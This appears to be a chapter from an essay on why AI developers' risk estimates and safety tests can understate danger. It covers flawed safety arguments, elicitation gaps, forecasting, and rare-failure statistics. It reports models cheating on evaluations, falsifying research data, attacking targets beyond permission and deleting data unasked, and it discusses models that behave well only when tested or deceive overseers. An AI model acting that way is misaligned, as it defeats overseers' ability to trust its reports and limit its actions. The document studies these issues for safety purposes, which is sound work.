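To the people who made them, the calculation about the atmosphere and the calculation about Castle Bravo both looked sound. Ord and colleagues propose a way to allow for this when a scientist claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Such a claim is really about how likely the catastrophe is if the scientist's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

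P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure the scientist reports. P(not A) is the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 0.000000001 to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The overall risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues' own example uses a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, which gives an overall risk of about one in a million.

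Almost all of the risk in these examples comes from the possibility of a flaw, so calculating a lower probability of disaster makes almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference in Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth by creating a black hole. Replacing one in a billion with that figure in the first example still gives a risk of 1 in 100,000.

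Nobody knows how often careful safety arguments are flawed, but 1 in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though a mistake can kill. Physicists are probably better at arithmetic, but a long calculation gives them many chances to make a mistake. One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, took about 30 steps to show that the risk of disaster was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be 0.3 per cent.

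The safety case for that accelerator contained a flaw that the experts had missed. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout history without destroying the planet, and Rutherford had reassured himself with a similar argument. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if it had not survived. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion a year, which is even lower than the original limit.

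Adding a second, independent argument for safety reduces the risk far more than making the first one more precise. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both will be flawed only one time in a million. If the risk of disaster when both are flawed is 1 per cent, the total risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings used this approach in their analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate at once. If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have made equally dangerous ones long ago. And if they could lose their charge, the survival of very dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter.

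Doubt about an argument can lower a middling estimate of risk as easily as raise it, but when the reported risk is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it and a great deal above. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They admit that their own paper might be wrong, but even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, their revised estimate of one in a million would only fall to about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

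For AI, the formula matters most when a developer claims that a risk is very small. Such a claim might appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of losing control of a model at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the case is seriously flawed, and the risk is 5 per cent if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in 200. These numbers are invented, and critics who see no plausible way for a model to escape control would put the 5 per cent much lower. But a 10 per cent chance of a flaw is not unreasonably high for a young field, since the designers of Castle Bravo made a serious error despite having far better theories of their bomb than AI developers have of their models. If the developer had put the risk at 5 per cent to begin with, a possible flaw would make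 much less difference.

### How much a list of disasters can prove

A list of the occasions when builders were wrong doesn't show how often they are wrong. The Castle Bravo nuclear test is famous because it went wrong, and few people write books about the tests that went as planned. Five disasters would be a failure rate of 50 per cent among 10 projects and 0.05 per cent among 10,000, but a chapter about the disasters would read the same either way.

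A fair list would also include cases in which the builders saw the danger early or overestimated it, such as LA-602 and the precautions before Ivy Mike. Another is the 1903 warning by Frederick Soddy, a colleague of Rutherford's, that the Earth might be a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator.

The best-known case of scientists who stopped in time is that of recombinant DNA, which researchers learned to make in the early 1970s by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In 1974 he and a group of colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of experiment. In February 1975 about 140 people,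 most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments they judged more dangerous. For the riskier experiments, researchers were to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

Berg and his colleagues probably overestimated the danger. As with GPT-2, the precautions may be the reason nothing bad happened. But the American authorities relaxed the rules within a few years, researchers went on to do far more of these experiments, and the epidemics some people had feared never came. The Asilomar meeting shows that scientists can recognise a possible danger before it has hurt anyone and act together on it. It was also easier for them to wait, because hardly any industry yet depended on the work.

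A second selection effect works against the optimists. As Tegmark and Bostrom noticed about the accelerator, people can only look back on disasters that somebody survived. Every misjudgement in the historical record was survivable, and would be even if fatal ones were quite likely. The long human record of getting away with mistakes is therefore weak evidence about mistakes that would kill everyone, though it is much better evidence about smaller accidents.

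The designers of Castle Bravo were highly competent, had full access to their own device and knew that lives depended on their figures, but they still got its power wrong by a factor of about two. Their case shows that such a mistake is possible even for a team with these advantages.

Estimating how often scientists make this kind of misjudgment requires a count of all the attempts. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and only Castle Bravo caused prompt harm to civilians, a rate of about 1.5 per cent. But Castle Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, and only a few of the 67 tests were firsts of that kind. If only those count, the rate is much higher, though the sample is too small to say how much. A critic who sees AGI as one more model in a long series will prefer the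 lower figure, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AGI to differ in kind from earlier models, would say that only the firsts are relevant.

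## Why tests can understate what a model can do

The result of a test on an AI model depends heavily on the testers, who choose the model's instructions, its tools and how long it can work. They can't be sure that they have found the best combination, so the model may be able to do more than the test shows.

If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has the ability to do so, unless it cheated or had already seen the solution. If it fails, the testers know only that it failed with that set-up, and the same weights might succeed with a better prompt or twice the time. A capability test therefore gives a lower bound. Suppose that T is the collection of set-ups the testers tried and S is the collection of all the set-ups that anybody could use. Then:

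highest score with any set-up in T ≤ highest score with any set-up in S

The left side is what the developer measures and the right side is what the model can do. Every set-up in T is also in S, so trying more set-ups can narrow the difference but never reverse it.

A test can also miss an ability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. A developer who makes five attempts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing only failures, and one who makes 100 attempts still has a 37 per cent chance, but somebody who runs the model 1,000 times will almost certainly see it succeed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 failures in a row. Running that many attempts is cheap for a short question but very expensive for a hacking task that takes hours.

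### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do at its best. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

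The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes most of the usual methods in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A test can fall short on any of these:

- Prompting. A model often does better if the prompt tells it to plan or to break the task into parts.
- Tools. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations may get them right if it can write a program and run it.
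- The harness. A good one guides a model through improving its answer step by step.
- The computing budget. Testers limit how many tokens a model can use, and a model that reaches the limit fails even if it was about to succeed.
- Further training. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more, can expose different abilities from those that prompting exposes.
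- Several agents. Copies of a model can criticise one another's answers or debate which is best.

AISI cites research in which methods like these improved a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

Developers don't always get the best performance from their own models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its model Claude Sonnet 3.6, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's own test, less than half what METR had got from its predecessor. The article's examples are cherry-picked, by its own account, so they show that developers can make this mistake but not how often they do.

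### One model with two scores

In the summer of 2026 a low score from GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's best models, surprised the company's staff. The model had solved open problems in mathematics, but it scored just 7.8 per cent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read the records of its games and found that the standard harness erases a model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long.

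OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning and summarise old material instead of dropping it. When the engineers turned on both settings, without changing the model's weights, its score on the public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and it wrote a sixth as much.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same test, both published on the day it launched, differ for a similar reason. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

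| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's worst score with OpenAI's memory features was 34 points higher than its best score without them. The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so a tester could have spent more and still underestimated what the model can do.

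Live Science reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of its prompts. That is a good reason to compare companies' models on the Standard harness, as ARC Prize still does. But a developer assessing how dangerous its model is needs the higher score, because its customers and its own internal agents will have the memory features.

OpenAI also had a reason to investigate its low score, since it sells models on their intelligence. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the 99.9 per cent figure. But a low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge is good news for a company that wants to release a model, so its staff may be less inclined to look for a fault in the test.

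### Tests that stop too soon

The computing budget is the easiest source of the gap to measure, because testers can raise it and compare the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest that testers typically use to the one in the experiment.

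| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
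| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models. The software benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference, so ordinary testing had probably already brought out nearly everything this method could.

Some of the gain also depends on feedback that people with a hard question usually don't have. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they were not. Hackers do get this feedback, because an attack either works or fails. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that a bigger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can in programming, mathematics and hacking.

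The token budget has a large effect on hacking test results. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's set of short hacking exercises only when they had a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with less than 30 million tokens. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI summarises such results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At 80 per cent reliability, the best models' horizon for hacking was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the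 longest tasks first.

Newer models also make better use of a large budget, so a fixed limit understates their ability more and makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

Spending more on a test run does not always improve the result, even in cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as their budgets grew. On BOTS v1, in which agents investigate attacks by searching through logs, the most expensive runs often did no better. The extra money tended to go on more searches after the agent had missed the important clue. The gains from better harnesses may also be limited. In a discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant doubted that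 better harnesses could raise scores on a well-known programming benchmark by more than a new generation of models does.

### Tests that the model cheats on

Testers can give a model plenty of time and still struggle to interpret its answers. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon on software tasks at 50 per cent reliability. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

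The result depended on how METR marked the cheating:

| How METR marked a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Nobody knows whether a model that cheated on a task could have done it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure avoids giving the model too much credit. That makes 11.3 hours a cautious estimate for judging whether the model is useful, but it may understate how dangerous the model is. Getting round the rules of a test also takes skill, which an agent could use to get round a security system.

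METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI provided. The company also had to approve the text before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The problem has continued with newer models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, says that the abilities a model needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks to its tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

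### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A developer could tolerate imprecise tests if it could predict each new ability from earlier models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues cast doubt on such predictions in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They collected tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which small models almost always failed and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

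The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the tests were marked. The usual tests gave no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the scores rose smoothly as the models grew.

Arithmetic shows how both papers can be right. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently. The middle column gives the chance of finishing the task. The last column gives the chance of finishing a task with 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones.

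| Accuracy on each step | All 10 steps correct | All 32 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

A researcher who counts only finished attacks on the 32-step network will see almost no successes and then a model that usually succeeds, even if measuring each step would show accuracy rising steadily from 80 to 99 per cent. The actual numbers will differ because real agents can retry failed steps and some steps are much harder than others.

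Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that a score can jump without a sudden change inside the model. But the harm from a cyberattack depends on whether the whole attack works, just as a score without partial credit depends on completing the whole task. Their point does help with prediction, because a developer can track a model's accuracy on single steps before the model can complete the task. However, the developer needs to measure that accuracy precisely. If it knows only that the next model will get between 92 and 98 per cent of steps right, the chance of completing ten steps could be anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent.

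Later researchers made some of these jumps more predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models a little on a task they could not yet do. This brought the ability out earlier, and in some cases let the researchers predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it. The same year, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice tests are still hard to forecast because they depend on how likely a model is to give each of the wrong answers, as well as the right one.

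Both methods start with a task that somebody has already chosen. Pachocki expects abilities to appear at lower prediction scores but does not know what they will be, so neither method would have helped OpenAI with them.

### How forecasts have fared

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

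AISI could not say exactly how far above the trend the results were, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The tests also had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones.

Forecasters outside government made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating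 progress.

A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, or three different problems between them. Solving two more problems than those models combined is a much less dramatic advance than five years of progress in a few weeks.

A later survey asked about METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the predicted increase had already happened, with more than seven months of the year left.

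Forecasters do not always guess too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that a survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI.

### The case that developers can see what is coming

Some critics think that tests are more likely to exaggerate what AI can do than to understate it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. He cites OpenAI's figures on how its staff use agents, in which the length of task that the agents completed with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

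Other tests support him. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

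Poor elicitation seems unlikely to explain these failures at OpenAI, where researchers use agents heavily. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the median researcher there used about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day in October. The agents completed only 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

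Naam's objection is strong against anyone who uses a benchmark score to estimate how soon AI will replace researchers. It is less reassuring about hacking, where a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded, and a model that would make a poor employee can still be very good at hacking.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence in the developers' favour. The company first published its safety framework in December 2023. A model can reach the framework's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

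On 7 August 2026, nearly four weeks before the launch, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring all the model's agents for dangerous actions.

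"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a test that gives only a lower bound, because it lets the developer act before it has proof. Proof came a few weeks later in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, which sets out the evidence for classing Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. While working on this test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. When outside or in-house experts had it target a hardened web browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

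OpenAI clearly recognised a dangerous ability before the public could use it. But it had an easier task than a developer facing an unfamiliar danger, because it had described this ability almost three years earlier, had tests ready, and had already placed earlier models one level below Critical. Staff were also using Astra before they knew how capable it was, which is why there was internal work to pause.

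### What developers can predict

A model's average score across many benchmarks is much easier to predict than any single ability. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index, which has risen by 14 points a year since the end of 2024, according to iXBT. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Astra did not break sharply from either trend, even though it was the first model at the Critical level.

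Average scores can rise steadily even when scores on individual tasks do not. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set of tests. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of jobs that involved writing code to run finished models.

Suppose an index contains 100 tasks, the best model can do 50 of them, and each new model can do ten more. A forecaster will predict the next model's score perfectly. But if nobody can tell which ten tasks come next, there is a 20 per cent chance that the next model will be able to do any given one of the remaining 50, such as shutting down a hospital's network.

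Developers usually know more than this, because related abilities tend to improve together. A company whose model has become much better at programming has good reason to test the model's hacking again. It can also use the steady average to decide how often to test, but it should not wait for a new product before testing again. Anthropic gave AISI a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, including the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first.

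## Why a clean test record says less than it seems

Developers test a model's dispositions by putting it in situations where it could do something harmful and recording whether it does. OpenAI reported such a test when it launched GPT-6 Astra, using hacking problems that were very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target it had permission to attack in 48 per cent of cases, while Astra did so in none.

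A clean test record is good news, but the model could still be dangerous. The harmful behaviour may be too rare to appear in the test, the test may differ from real use in some way that matters, or the model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose that a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The probability that *n* test runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time, solve:

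(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When the failure rate *p* is small, the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

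A developer that sees no failures in 10,000 tests can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people then run the model a million times a day, it could fail nearly 300 of those times.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released at the model's launch, describes a test based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI simulated what Astra would have done next in each task. A monitoring program rated each response for misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the action seems to belong to a broader plan against the user's wishes. No response got a 4. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of such responses could still be as high as 1 in 18,000, or 55 a day at a million runs a day. Another 34 responses got a 3, for actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object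 to, such as deleting stored data without asking. At a million runs a day, that rate would mean more than 600 such actions a day.

A small test can miss rare misbehaviour, just as it can miss a rare ability. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who had stopped after 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

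More runs can provide reassurance, however. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. This puts the upper limit on its falsification rate with those prompts at 1.5 in 10,000, well below the 17 in 10,000 that Apollo found without the explanation. But all these runs were versions of one task, so they are weak evidence of how Astra behaves in other tasks.

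The rule gives an upper limit rather than a best guess, and the true rate may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should combine a clean record with everything else they know, because a deliberately cautious figure can backfire in later calculations. For example, if a model has no connection to the internet, its developer has good reason to think it attacks websites much less often than 3/*n*.

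### How much testing can prove

Engineers who write software for aircraft met this problem decades ago. A common requirement for a civil airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much testing it would take to show that a program meets it. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

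*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. For even a 50 per cent chance of a billion more hours, the testers would need to have seen a billion already, or about 114,000 years. An AI developer can run many copies of a model at once, but 10,000 copies would still take more than 11 years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

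Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling this out seems to require another long period of testing. For a language model, the usual repair is more training, which may change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the original fault.

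Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can have good reasons to trust a program before testing it, such as a simple design or a small change to a program that already worked. But someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to be confident about a million hours must be almost as confident before the test as after it. AI developers have less basis for such confidence, since nobody designed the model's weights by hand and each generation can differ greatly from the last.

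Even if all of a developer's earlier models were safe, the next one might not be. If *n* products made by the same method have all succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight safe models, that gives a 10 per cent chance that the ninth is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini think this calculation is probably too optimistic, because new products are rarely as similar to the old ones as the calculation assumes.

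### Forecasting failures before they happen

Developers can learn more from their tests by recording how close the model came to failing. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe answer now may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test query. They then measure how the highest probability rises as they add queries, and extend the trend to larger numbers.

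Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The probability has gone from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that the exponent will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query |
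|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

The developer in this invented example would probably see no harmful answers if it ran each of its 1,000 queries once. Based on the forecast, it should still expect a fairly effective query among the first 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72 per cent, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though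 a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it is free to act.

In these experiments, the simulated deployment was at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, while models in use answer billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. In practice, people who want harmful help adapt their requests to the model, and customers find new uses for it.

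### Tests that differ from real use

AISI got a different result from OpenAI's hacking test when it put Astra in a difficult simulated hacking exercise. The model seemed to have been left with internet access by accident, though it could not reach any real systems. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When AISI changed the instructions to forbid internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500.

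OpenAI's own test gave Astra only two planted targets. OpenAI acknowledges that zero attacks on them does not show that Astra would respect every limit in the real world. The 3/*n* rule cannot show this either, because it applies only to situations like those in the test. A million more runs of the same test might also have produced no attacks.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares testing AI with testing cars. A manufacturer can learn a good deal about real crashes by crashing a test car, and if it misses something, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky, who wrote before the agents of 2026 existed, describes four problems that make AI harder to test.

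He names the *Lance Armstrong problem* after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, until investigators found he had been doping throughout. Suppose a developer catches its model lying, changes the training, and then catches it less often. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at lying or at judging when it would get caught, and might still lie whenever nobody could check.

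The *King Lear problem* can arise even if a model behaves perfectly during testing. In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him while he has power and turn on him once they have it. A developer can watch how a model behaves while people are able to switch it off, but cannot safely test how it behaves when they are unable to. Karnofsky mentions Volkswagen, whose cars turned on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests and gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and by working out how the software did it. Neither method would be easy to apply to a model that might one day be able to take control from people.

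The *lab mice problem* is that researchers need to study abilities that current models lack, as if doctors could experiment only on mice. When Karnofsky wrote about this, few models seemed to deceive their supervisors, so researchers had little to study. They now have real misbehaviour to work on, such as GPT-5.6 Sol falsifying data in 36 of 100 runs of Apollo's research task, but a more capable model may misbehave in other ways.

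Karnofsky compares preparing for AI far more capable than people to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. Such systems might work together so well that using one to supervise another would be useless, and safety methods that worked on earlier models could fail without any visible sign. Karnofsky isn't confident either way about whether this will happen.

### Failures that come from growing ability

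In *Truth and Advantage*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares replied to a draft of Karnofsky's article. He agreed that the problems it listed were real but thought it left out an important one: a model can become dangerous by getting better at its job, without ever hiding anything.

His example is a developer that wants its AI to believe the Earth is flat. While the AI is weak, the developer can easily do this by training it on the writings of people who believe it. But the AI also learns trigonometry, how shadows work, and where Alexandria and Syene are on a map. Once it can combine these, it can work out from the shadows in the two cities that the Earth is round, as Eratosthenes did. Every earlier test of its beliefs was accurate, and the AI had not been hiding what it believed.

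Soares argues that a developer may be unable to catch the idea while it is forming, because there may be no half-formed belief to catch, only ordinary skills such as trigonometry, which the developer cannot remove without ruining the AI. He thinks the same is true of harmful opportunities. Whether deceiving its operators would help an AI with some task is a fact about the world, and a sufficiently capable AI will tend to discover it. Training the AI to avoid the idea might not be enough, because it could reach the same idea through reasoning that the training did not cover. Soares gives the example of Paul Tibbets, the pilot who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, whose mother had probably taught him not to hurt people.

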